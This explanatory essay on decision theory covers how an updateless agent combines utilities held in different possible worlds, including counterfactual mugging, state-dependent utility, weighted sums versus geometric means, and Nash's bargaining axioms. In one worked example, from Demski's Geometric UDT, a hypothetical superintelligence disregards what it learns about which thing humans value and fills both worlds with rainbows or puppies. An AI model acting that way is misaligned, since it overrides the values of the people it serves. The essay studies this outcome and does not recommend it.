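# Scale invariance and utility normalisation when combining preferences held in different possible worlds

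## What does it mean to combine preferences across possible worlds?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about things that bear on its choice. The standard answer is to maximise expected utility. The agent assigns a probability to each situation it might be in, scores how good each option would be in each situation, and takes the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. This method uses a single utility function, which is one way of scoring outcomes that holds in every situation. But what an agent wants can differ from one situation to another. A student who may turn out to love either medicine or music has to pick courses now, and how she would score the same timetable depends on which she comes to love.

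A world here is a possible situation with its own utility function. Combining preferences across worlds means turning several utility functions into one ranking of the agent's options. Economists face a similar problem when they combine different people's preferences, as do moral philosophers when they weigh rival moral theories. Combining preferences across worlds is hardest to avoid for an agent that chooses its actions for all the worlds together, before it learns which one it is in.

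### Choosing before observing

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do after each possible observation, such as taking an umbrella if the forecast is rain and leaving it at home otherwise. A textbook agent updates its probabilities on what it observes and then does what is best for the world it believes it is in. Its actions across all possible observations form an updateful policy. An updateless agent ranks whole policies using the probabilities it held before it observed anything, and then follows the best one. It still uses its observations, since the best policy may prescribe different acts after different observations. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor writes in *UDT1.01* (2024) that "observations are for locating yourself", not for eliminating the branches that did not happen.

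The usual example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has come up tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
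| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 |

Refusing is better in the tails column, but paying is better by $4,950 on average over both columns. Nesov notes that if the agent had known of the game beforehand, it could have signed a contract with a third party that would cost it $1,000 if it refused, but here it has no such chance. An updateless agent pays, but according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the two main schools of decision theory both advise refusal. These are causal decision theory, which scores an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory, which scores an act by what it is evidence for.

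Commenters on Nesov's post raised an awkward case in which a different being, "No-mega", gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, then at Nesov's stakes paying is the better policy only if p is below about a third. The updateless agent's decision therefore depends on its prior, because worlds it now knows to be unreal keep the weight they had at the start.

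The same reasoning applies without an uncannily accurate predictor. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to the other player. She does better the less the other player suspects that her card is high, so she is tempted to show a low card. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high. To protect herself in the world where she draws high, she has to keep her card hidden in the world where she draws low.

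An agent's policy can also affect which observations it makes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an automated stock trader and a blackmailer who can read its code. The blackmailer will release a virus that costs the trader $150 million unless it wires him $100 million, but only if he is quite sure that the trader would pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the trader less than refusing. But a trader whose policy is to refuse never faces the demand.

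An updateless agent ranks whole policies because choosing each act separately can leave it with a worse combination of acts. In Wei Dai's original updateless proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent picked the single act with the best expectation from the prior standpoint. Dai later found an apparent counterexample and changed the rule so that the agent optimises its whole policy. Suppose an agent may wake in a red room or a blue one, and Omega pays $10 if its policy is to say "yes" in both, $6 if it is to say "no" in both, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to say "no" in the blue room does best to say "no" in the red room too, so it gets $6, when choosing a whole policy would have got it $10. Diffractor compares the versions of the agent in different situations to players in a game. If they are updateless, they share one utility function and only have to coordinate.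 If they update, each cares only about its own branch, so their utility functions differ, much as different people's do.

Demski and Garrabrant say that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. To rank policies, the earlier self must also foresee how much the outcomes in each situation matter.

### Utility without a natural unit or zero

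In counterfactual mugging, the payoffs in both worlds are in dollars, so averaging them seems unproblematic. Suppose instead that the coin also determines what the agent cares about. On heads it wants money, while on tails it doesn't care about money and wants to keep a family ring, which Omega asks for. The agent can still tell which policy is better in each case, but nothing in the example determines how much money on heads would make up for losing the ring on tails.

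Utility numbers do not make preferences in different possible worlds comparable, because the method that produces them leaves their zero and unit arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this method, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with three holidays. Someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. To find out how much more, we offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4. Each number in the second set is four times its counterpart in the first, plus one, and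 both sets describe the person's preferences equally well.

The general result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies to a person whose preferences over lotteries are complete (any two can be ranked), transitive, continuous and independent. Continuity requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged. If the person's preferences meet these four conditions, there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. This function is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions that give this ranking are exactly those of the form au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. Multiplying by a changes the scale, or the size of the unit,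 and adding b moves the zero.

The ratio between differences stays the same under every such change. In both assignments, the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff is a third of the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok. "Cardiff is worth 5" carries no information by itself. Two ways of writing down the mugging show that b can be chosen freely. Nesov counts the money that changes hands. Dai writes the game as a short computer program and swaps the faces of the coin. His agent starts with a balance of $100, and he counts what it has at the end, so each of Nesov's figures goes up by 100. The difference between the policies' expected values is $4,950 either way.

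This freedom causes a familiar problem when we compare people. Two travellers may agree on every lottery over the three cities, even though one would be delighted to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point about Alice and Bob. There is no basis for equating Alice's utility of 10 with Bob's, because no preferences span the two of them. The same problem arises between worlds if the agent's utility function in each world comes only from the lotteries it would accept there, since each function then has its own arbitrary a and b.

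### Preferences over all worlds together

Dai's post of 2009 approaches the matter from the other end, with the combined preferences already in hand. It treats each universe that might be the real one as a program, P₁, P₂ and so on, and the complete course of events in each as that program's execution history, E₁, E₂ and so on. The agent's own decision procedure is a subroutine that some of the programs call. In the most general case, its preferences are a utility function U on whole vectors ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, which assigns one number to everything that happens in all the programs taken together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the resulting rule for policies formally. For each policy f, let M(f, E) be the probability that the vector of histories would be E if the agent followed f. The agent picks the f with the highest value of

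EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), summed over all vectors E.

If U is given, the preferences are already combined. The problem is how to construct U when we have only a separate utility function for each world.

Dai identifies a condition under which U comes apart into familiar pieces. If the agent's preferences about what happens in one program are independent of what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each of them can represent those preferences. With two programs:

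U(E₁, E₂) = p₁u₁(E₁) + p₂u₂(E₂).

Without independence, the split fails. Suppose there are two programs, each with a history that can be red or blue, and the agent wants only that the histories match, so U is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. If U were a sum of contributions from each program, let r₁ and b₁ be the contributions of red and blue in the first program, and r₂ and b₂ those in the second. The matching cases require r₁ + r₂ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1, so the four numbers add up to 2. The mismatched cases require r₁ + b₂ = 0 and b₁ + r₂ = 0, so the same four numbers add up to 0. Both totals cannot hold, so U cannot be written as such a sum.

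Even where the split succeeds, it does not determine which part of a term is probability and which is utility. If u₁ is tripled and p₁ is cut to a third, p₁u₁ is unchanged, and rescaling the weights to add up to one does not alter the ranking. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, describe the general difficulty: when beliefs and utilities are both subjective, a high value may reflect a state that the agent thinks likely or one in which it cares a great deal. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory avoids this by assuming that learning the true state never changes how the agent ranks outcomes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls State Neutrality. An agent violates this assumption if, for example, it prefers money to a ring when a coin lands heads and the ring to money when it lands tails.

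### Local and cross-world preferences

So far, each world's utility function has depended only on what happens in that world. Such preferences are called local. For example, an agent has a local preference if it wants puppies in the world where it turns out to love puppies and does not care what happens in the others. A cross-world preference is held in one world but also concerns what happens in others. One example, from the discussion of Abram Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, is "I value paperclips, even in the world where I value staples". In a later essay, *Geometric UDT*, Demski calls the holders of such preferences "nosy neighbors", a name credited to Diffractor.

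The commenter who supplied the paperclip example doubted that it made sense. Demski replied by putting it in the first person, so that the actual agent values paperclips being made in a counterfactual world where its counterpart does not value them. *Geometric UDT* adds that this does not require believing that other worlds are real. A utility function may depend on facts in one world that describe another. Such facts can exist, for instance, because somebody in the first world runs a detailed simulation of the second, or because mathematics includes a specification of both.

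A dispute in statistics bears on whether such preferences are coherent. Some doctors hold that killing a patient with an experimental drug is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. Scoring a decision this way requires knowing what would have happened under the alternative. Critics had argued that utilities of this kind violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Koch and colleagues prove that they satisfy the axioms if the preferences range over full lists of what would happen under each decision, but can violate them if the preferences range only over realised outcomes. Their alternatives are decisions rather than worlds, but Dai's vectors already apply the same remedy, which is to describe the outcome fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. This shows that such preferences can be coherent, but it doesn't settle whether an agent ought to care what happens in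 a world where it wants something else.

Dai's split can still hold when preferences held in one world concern another. Suppose the utility function held in world 1 is g(E₁) + h(E₂), and the one held in world 2 is u₂(E₂). Their weighted sum is w₁g(E₁) + [w₁h(E₂) + w₂u₂(E₂)], which still has one term for each world. But the term in brackets no longer represents what the agent would want if it found itself in world 2, because it includes the preferences about world 2 that the agent would hold in world 1. An updateless agent in world 2 will act on this combined term.

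Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging requires no cross-world preferences. The agent on heads may care only about its own $10,000. But the policy's choice on tails has a consequence on heads, because Omega's payment there depends on it. Local preferences are therefore enough to make the agent trade a loss in one world against a gain in another, which requires an exchange rate or a way to make the trade without one.

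### The sum and the product

Uᵢ(π) is the utility that a policy π yields in world i, and wᵢ is the weight of that world. The weights are usually the prior probabilities, though a comment on *Geometric UDT* suggests that for an updateless agent they are closer to a "caring measure", meaning how much the agent cares about each branch.

The weighted sum multiplies each world's utility by its weight and adds the results: w₁U₁(π) + w₂U₂(π) + …

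A world's gain is the utility of π in that world minus a zero point zᵢ. The weighted product raises each gain to the power of that world's weight and multiplies the results: (U₁(π) − z₁)^w₁ × (U₂(π) − z₂)^w₂ × … If the weights add up to one, this is the weighted geometric mean of the gains. Demski bases a proposal for updateless agents on a product of this kind.

Both formulas use numbers whose unit and zero are chosen arbitrarily and separately in each world, but the resulting ranking of policies is not supposed to depend on those choices. What must an agent know about each world, besides its preferences over lotteries there, to compute either formula?

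## Why does adding utilities across worlds require a common scale?

To compute the weighted sum, an agent must know how large each world's unit of utility is compared with the others, but it can leave the zeros wherever they happen to be. Both facts are easier to see if we split each world's weight into two factors. Let pᵢ be the probability of world i. Let kᵢ be a positive number, the scale factor, that converts utility in that world's own unit into a unit common to all the worlds. The value of a policy π is then

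V(π) = p₁k₁U₁(π) + p₂k₂U₂(π) + …

If we add a constant cᵢ to every utility in each world i, the value of every policy rises by p₁k₁c₁ + p₂k₂c₂ + …. This amount is the same for all policies as long as the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities, so the differences between policies do not change. That is why Nesov and Dai could count gains and losses in counterfactual mugging from different starting points and still agree. But if we double every utility in world 1 without halving k₁, world 1 gets twice as much weight relative to the others, and a different policy may have the highest value.

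The formula uses only the product of probability and scale. Suppose one agent considers two worlds equally likely but counts a unit of utility in the second as three units in the first. Another agent counts the units equally but considers the second world three times as likely as the first. The two agents will always make the same choices, so we cannot tell them apart by observing what they choose.

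### Different probabilities behind the same choices

Economists and statisticians call this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility, where a state is one of the ways things might turn out. Much of decision theory since Savage has tried to infer people's probabilities from their choices, and Savage's theorem seemed to yield exactly one probability for each event. His assumption that learning the true state never changes how a person ranks outcomes is not enough to guarantee a unique probability, because a gain may still matter more in one state than in another.

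Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane set out the problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a person's choices maximise the sum of p(s)u(f(s)) over all states s, where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s and the utility function u is the same in every state. Take any other probabilities q that leave no state at zero, and give each state its own utility function:

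u_s(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x).

Then q(s)u_s(f(s)) equals p(s)u(f(s)) in every state, so the two sums are equal for every act. Each u_s is u multiplied by the positive number p(s)/q(s), so it ranks outcomes the same way u does, and Savage's axioms hold under either description. Since q was arbitrary, the person's choices are compatible with every probability assignment that gives each state a positive probability.

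Baccelli illustrates this with a person who is always indifferent between winning x if an event E happens and y if it doesn't, and winning y if E happens and x if it doesn't. These preferences fit a probability of 1/2 for E, which is the usual conclusion, but they fit 1/3 equally well if every prize is worth twice as much to the person when E happens.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give an example with two currencies and three possible states. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to money is indifferent among three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing in the others. If a dollar is worth the same in every state, the states must be equally likely. But the tickets can also be described as paying 100, 125 and 150 yen. If instead a yen is worth the same in every state,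 the probabilities must satisfy 100q₁ = 125q₂ = 150q₃. Since they add up to one, they are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| State | Yen per dollar | Probability if dollars hold their value | Probability if yen hold their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

An observer who assumes constant dollars and one who assumes constant yen will always predict the same choice from this agent, but they will disagree by seven percentage points about how likely the agent considers the first state.

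### Attempts to recover a unique probability

Ramsey hoped to start from an event that the agent does not care about in itself, so that every prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. If the agent is indifferent between getting the better prize when the event happens and getting it when the event doesn't, the agent must give the event a probability of 1/2. But choices alone cannot show that an event is of this kind, since a person who gives the event a probability of 1/3 can be indifferent in the same way. Baccelli objects that this approach assumes the problem is already solved. Robert Nau accepts that choices do not reveal probabilities. He would treat probabilities as basic and learn about them only from what people tell us.

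The economist Jacques Drèze found a less obvious route to a common scale in 1961. It works when the agent can influence which state comes about, so that the probabilities differ between acts. Suppose there are two states. We can redescribe the agent's choices by multiplying each state's probability by a number, m₁ or m₂, and dividing the utilities in that state by the same number. The new probabilities must still add up to one. If both states have probability 1/2 whatever the agent does, this requires only that m₁ + m₂ = 2, which has infinitely many solutions. But if a second act makes the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, then 3m₁ + m₂ = 4 must also hold, and the only solution is m₁ = m₂ = 1, which is the original description.

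Baccelli proves more generally that the description is unique if the agent's acts supply as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. Lists are linearly independent when none is a weighted combination of the others. The proof assumes that the utility of an outcome in a given state does not vary with the act. Influence helps because an agent that works to make one state more likely shows how much better it is to be in that state than in another, a comparison that bets at fixed probabilities never require.

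Baccelli shows that the same mathematics covers some agents without this kind of influence, provided they depart from expected utility. Many writers had concluded that only such influence could help. For example, an agent may be unsure which of several probability assignments is right and judge each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. It uses the lowest probability of rain when it considers a bet on rain and the highest when it considers a bet against. The probabilities therefore vary with the act even though the agent has no power over the weather, and under the same assumptions its choices can reveal the whole set of assignments. Baccelli concludes that the problem remains unsolvable within expected utility proper, where the probabilities are fixed.

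An updateless agent that uses the weighted sum in counterfactual mugging is in this last position. Its policy affects what Omega pays on heads, but not how the coin lands. Unlike the people whom economists observe, it knows that the coin is fair, so only the scale is unknown. We could work out the scale from a record of how the agent trades gains on heads against losses on tails, but the agent is still trying to decide how to make that trade.

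### Looking for a prize of constant value

A prize worth the same in every world would provide a common unit. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, looks for such a prize in order to define probabilities by betting odds, and finds that each candidate fails in some cases. Money fails when its value depends on the event being bet on. Suppose someone thinks hyperinflation is 20% likely and expects a dollar to buy a tenth as much if it happens. They will prefer a bet that pays $1 if there is no hyperinflation to one that pays $10 if there is. An observer who assumed a dollar was worth the same either way would infer that they put the chance of hyperinflation below 1 in 11.

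Matolcsi next tries pleasant experiences, such as eating a piece of chocolate, and tests them on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with an independent probability r. Her probability for heads is the value of r at which she is indifferent between the two.

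If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the options are equally good when 1/2 = r/2 + r, so r is 1/3. If two are no better than one, only the chance of eating at least one matters. The condition is then 1/2 = r/2 + [1 − (1 − r)²]/2, so r is about 0.382. So her probability for a coin toss depends on how she values repeated experiences.

Matolcsi's preferred candidate is a happy planet that comes into existence far away, out of reach of anything on Earth. It works for everyday questions such as rain or hyperinflation but fails for more abstract ones, because one more planet may add less value in a universe already full of life.

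A common scale is harder to find for an agent that wants money if a coin lands heads and a family ring if it lands tails. The agent needs something that it values equally in both worlds, but to know that it had found such a thing, it would already need to compare its utilities across them.

### When the scale makes a difference

Many decisions do not depend on the scales. If the agent can tell the worlds apart, and each world's utility depends only on the action aᵢ it takes there, the sum is p₁k₁U₁(a₁) + p₂k₂U₂(a₂) + …, and the agent can maximise each term separately. Multiplying a term by a positive number does not change which action makes it largest, so every choice of scales yields the same policy.

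More generally, the scales are irrelevant exactly when a single policy is best in every world. Such a policy has the highest sum whatever the weights are. Conversely, a policy that has the highest sum at any weights must be best in each world, because it still has the highest sum when that world's weight is so large that the others are negligible. The student who has to choose courses before she knows whether she will love medicine or music has no such policy, because she has to take the same courses either way.

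A pair of examples in *Geometric UDT* shows the difference once we add a scale factor. Seconds after its builders switch it on, a machine superintelligence will find out whether humans value puppies or rainbows, which are equally likely. In the rainbow world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. In the puppy world, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to produce. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. In the second example the preferences are cross-world, so people who value rainbows want them in the puppy world just as much as in their own, and people who value puppies want them equally in both worlds too. Let the rainbow world's scale factor be 1 and the puppy world's be k.

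| Policy | Sum with local preferences | Sum with cross-world preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value in each world | 50 + 45k | 50 + 45k |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45k | 90k |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 50 + 45k |

With local preferences, the policy of making what humans value in each world is best for every positive k. With cross-world preferences, that policy's total utility is exactly halfway between the totals for "always rainbows" and "always puppies", so it never beats both. Demski's figures correspond to k = 1, where "always rainbows" wins by 100 to 90. Demski uses this example to show that an updateless agent may disregard what it learns about human values.

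But once k exceeds 10/9, the agent makes puppies in both worlds. An 11% change in one unit, or a rise in the puppy world's probability from 50% to about 53%, is enough to reverse its choice in both worlds. If a puppy and a rainbow count equally, the difficulty of producing puppies explains why the puppy world's figure is lower than 100. But it is a separate assumption that they count equally to people who love one and people who love the other.

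### Counterfactual mugging in two units

In counterfactual mugging the preferences are local, but no policy is best in both worlds. Paying is better on heads and refusing is better on tails. Let h be the scale factor for a dollar on heads and t the scale factor for a dollar on tails. Refusing has a sum of zero, and the sum for paying is

½ × 10,000h − ½ × 100t = 5,000h − 50t.

This is positive exactly when t is less than 100h, so paying is the better policy as long as a dollar on tails counts for less than 100 times as much as a dollar on heads. If the two count equally, the advantage of paying, measured in heads dollars, is 4,950, as in *Counterfactual Mugging*. If a dollar on tails counts 50 times as much, the advantage falls to 2,500. If it counts 200 times as much, paying is worse by 5,000.

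Nesov's calculation sets both factors to one without comment. That is reasonable when the agent wants money for the same purposes either way, and the threshold leaves a wide margin for error. Changing the odds can have the same effect as changing the units. If heads has probability p, paying is better when t/h is below 100p/(1 − p). An agent that counts a tails dollar 100 times as much and faces a fair coin is therefore indifferent about paying, and so is an agent that counts the dollars equally and gives heads a chance of 1 in 101.

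Now suppose Omega asks for the ring instead of the $100, and losing it lowers the agent's utility on tails by one unit. Handing it over is better exactly when that unit counts for less than $10,000 on heads, but the agent's preferences within each world don't determine whether it counts for $10 or $10 million.

Commenters on Nesov's post devised stakes that also look hard to compare. In one version, Omega would have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but on tails it asks the agent to murder 15 people. An agent whose values don't depend on the coin can at least ask what odds they would accept between such outcomes. If the agent's values change with the coin, no single set of preferences covers both outcomes, unless the agent also has preferences about the two worlds taken together.

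### One weight for each world

If only the product of probability and scale affects the choice, an updateless agent might do without the two factors. It could attach a single weight to each world, which says how much it cares about what happens there. Dai discusses this idea in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), which considers four things that the probability of a possible world might mean:

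- how strongly one believes that this world is the only real one
- how strongly one believes that one is in it, if all possible worlds are real
- how real the world is, if some are more real than others
- how much one cares about it, if all are real

Dai leans towards the last of these. An agent's starting probabilities should express complete ignorance, but any way of specifying them adds information. For instance, a prior that favours worlds with short descriptions depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Such an arbitrary choice is awkward in a belief, but perhaps less so in a value.

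On this view, an updateless agent can rank its policies without resolving the ambiguity that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane found about which part of a weight is belief. The philosopher Edward Elliott argues in his draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* that two descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If so, there may be a fact about what the agent believes that its choices do not show, but it does not need that fact to choose a policy.

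The combined weight also makes some proposals easier to compare. *Geometric UDT* recommends replacing the agent's "honest" prior with a "fair" one, so that the agent doesn't sacrifice one hypothesis about its values entirely to another. The agent could get the same weighted sum by keeping its honest probabilities and changing the scales.

One objection in the comments on Dai's post is that an agent free to choose its weights might as well choose a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything goes its way. The reply was that people do care about other worlds, and that they don't change their weights this way for the same reason they don't assign infinite utility to everything. Even someone convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets. This answers the objection that an agent could adopt any weights it likes,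 but it assumes that people already have stable ones. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, lists Dai, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant as holders of the view and calls it "a bit unmotivated", on the grounds that probabilities should not depend entirely on preferences.

Counterfactual mugging is a somewhat difficult case for this view. Dai's version of caring assumes that all the worlds are real, so an agent might pay for the sake of a version of itself that really receives the $10,000. Nesov rules out this reason in a postscript, which stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse and that the agent does not care about the rest. To pay, the agent must then give weight to a heads world that is merely possible. The agent can use the weighted sum to work out what follows from that weight, but the sum gives it no reason to assign the weight.

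A measure of how much the agent cares about each world does not supply a common scale either, because the weight on a world depends on the unit of utility used there. If we restate the heads payoffs in cents instead of dollars, every figure becomes 100 times as large, and the weight on heads has to fall to a hundredth of its value for the agent to choose as before. So "the agent cares equally about both worlds" has no definite meaning until someone says what counts as an equal gain in each. A definite comparison would be an exchange rate, for instance that $10,000 on heads just makes up for the loss of the ring on tails.

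The agent can't get that rate from the coin either. It knows that heads and tails are equally likely, but equal probabilities produce equal weights only if the scale factors are also equal. *PSA* suggests dropping the measure over worlds and adding up everything we care about across all possible realities, using a number system that can handle infinite totals. Even if that worked, it would remove only the probabilities from the formula, and the agent would still need a common unit for what it adds.

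Dai concedes that interpreting probabilities as degrees of care adds another hard problem to those classed as "values", and that it may never be solved. For an agent whose aims differ between worlds, that problem includes setting the exchange rates between the worlds' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum from axioms about lotteries but does not determine these rates. The agent could fix them by a rule, such as giving every world's utilities the same range or the same variance, or treat them as part of its values and decide directly how much money on heads the ring is worth.

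## How does the geometric mean avoid comparing scales?

The weighted product makes a common unit unnecessary by multiplying the worlds' gains where the weighted sum adds their utilities. Let gᵢ(π) be the gain of policy π in world i, measured from that world's zero point, and let the world's weight be its probability pᵢ. If every gain is positive, the score of a policy is

G(π) = g₁(π)^p₁ × g₂(π)^p₂ × …

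Now change the unit in world 1, so that every gain there becomes a times as large. World 1's factor becomes

(a × g₁)^p₁ = a^p₁ × g₁^p₁.

The factor a^p₁ is the same for every policy, so multiplying all the scores by it leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant b to world 1's utilities also leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the agent sets the zero point at the utility of a named policy or outcome. That utility also rises by b, so b cancels when the agent subtracts the zero point.

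Logarithms give an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. A logarithm turns products into sums and powers into multiples, and it preserves order, so the policy with the highest G also has the highest value of

log G(π) = p₁ log g₁(π) + p₂ log g₂(π) + …

Here a change of unit in world 1 adds p₁ log a to every policy's score, so the ranking stays the same.

Suppose the student choosing between courses in medicine and music has ten places in her timetable and thinks it 60% likely that she will love medicine. In that world, each medicine course is worth 3 units and each music course nothing. In the other world, each music course is worth 2 units and each medicine course nothing. A timetable without any course she loves is worth zero in either world. She can switch to a unit a thousand times smaller for the music world, so that each music course there is worth 2,000, without changing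 her preferences.

| Medicine and music courses | Sum | Sum, new unit | Product | Product, new unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 16 | 1,614.4 | 11.7 | 185.8 |
| 6 and 4 | 14 | 3,210.8 | 13.0 | 206.3 |
| 4 and 6 | 12 | 4,807.2 | 12.0 | 190.2 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 6,403.6 | 8.9 | 140.8 |
| 0 and 10 | 8 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

If she goes by the sum, she takes only medicine courses before the change and only music courses after it. If she goes by the product, she takes six medicine courses and four music courses both times, because the change multiplies every score by the same factor, 1,000^0.4 or about 15.8. This split matches her probabilities. The product divides places in proportion to the weights whenever each place is worth a fixed amount in the world where it counts and the zero point is having no such places, however much a place is worth. The drawback is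 that she would still take only four music courses even if there were some sense in which a music course really mattered a thousand times as much as a medicine course.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, apply the same remedy in game theory. The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members act separately. It is the group's best possible total payoff divided by its worst total in an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. In one of their games, tripling one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium but raises this ratio from 6/4 to 13/8. When they replace totals with products of gains, the ratio is 9/4 both before and after the tripling.

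### Averaging inside a world, multiplying across worlds

If a policy leaves some things to chance within a world, the agent takes the ordinary expected utility in that world, subtracts the zero point, and uses the geometric mean only to combine the worlds.

Using the geometric mean within a world as well would contradict the preferences that define utility there. Suppose a policy yields a gain of either 16 or 1 in some world, with equal chances. Its expected gain is 8.5, so by the definition of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the agent prefers it to a certain gain of 5. But the geometric mean of 16 and 1 is 4, so using it would rank the certain gain higher.

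The order of the two operations also affects how the agent ranks policies that involve a coin toss. Let two worlds be equally likely, and let policy A yield gains of 9 and 1 in them while policy B yields 1 and 9. Each policy has a score of √9, or 3. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between A and B, its expected gain is 5 in each world, so the coin toss scores 5. If it instead scored each result first and then averaged the scores, it would get 3 and be indifferent. With the prescribed order, the agent can prefer a coin toss between two policies to either policy, which violates Independence.

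Economists disagree about the same order of operations when they combine the interests of different people. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, discuss Peter Diamond's example of an extra unit of utility that can either go for certain to a particular one of two perfect twins or be assigned by a fair coin toss. Someone who first averages each twin's utility over the coin's outcomes can prefer the toss, as many people do, but someone who first combines the twins' utilities within each outcome has no reason to. The usual reason for preferring the toss is that it is fairer to the twins. It is harder to say why favouring one possible world over another would be unfair, particularly when only one of them is real.

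### Probability as an exponent

With the product, an agent can no longer offset a change in a world's probability by changing that world's utility scale, because changing the scale multiplies every score by the same constant, while the probability is an exponent. If the student thinks it 70% likely that she will love medicine, she takes seven medicine courses, and no change of units would have led her to take seven at 60%.

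This also removes the part of the ambiguity that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane found in choices based on expected utility that comes from scale. Suppose an agent that uses the product is indifferent between doubling its gain in world 1 and quadrupling its gain in world 2. Then 2^p₁ = 4^p₂, so p₁ is twice p₂, and if there are only these two worlds, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Doubling a gain is the same change in every unit, so an observer who knows the zero points can work out the exponents from such choices. But the observer could not tell whether an exponent reflects how likely the agent considers a world or how much the agent cares about that world. Shilov and colleagues let their exponents stand for the importance or bargaining power of the parties.

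*Geometric UDT* gives the product both with and without probabilities as exponents, and notes that including them makes the result depend less on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we split a world with probability p and gain g in two according to some irrelevant detail, so that each half has probability p/2 and the same gain. Together the halves contribute g^(p/2) × g^(p/2) = g^p, the same as the original world. Without the exponents, the gain would enter the product twice.

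Even with exponents, some of the dependence remains. If the two halves have gains of 9 and 1, they count for 5 when we treat them as chances inside one world, but for 3 when we treat them as separate worlds. The agent therefore has to decide which uncertainties separate worlds and which belong inside one. With the weighted sum, this decision would not affect its choice, provided all the utilities are in the same unit.

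### Nash's axioms

The product of gains comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked which agreement two people should expect to reach when they can cooperate in several ways. He assigned zero utility to the outcome without cooperation, so each person's utility could still be multiplied by any positive number without changing the preferences it represents. He also assumed that the two can agree to let chance decide between any two bargains. This makes the set of available utility pairs convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points.

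Nash did not list scale invariance as a separate axiom. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, puts it first among four conditions on the solution:

- Scale invariance: if we multiply one person's utilities by a positive number, that person's utility at the solution changes by the same factor, and the other's stays the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out but the solution remains available, it is still the solution.
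- Symmetry: if the set of available pairs looks the same when the two people swap places, both get the same utility.
- Pareto optimality: no available agreement is better for both than the solution.

Despite its name, the second condition is unrelated to the Independence axiom for lotteries. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the point with the highest product of gains.

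His proof starts from that point and chooses units in which it becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a small chance of it into (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. The available set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two people and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing the unavailable points does not change this choice. Scale invariance permits the change of units at the start and the change back at the end.

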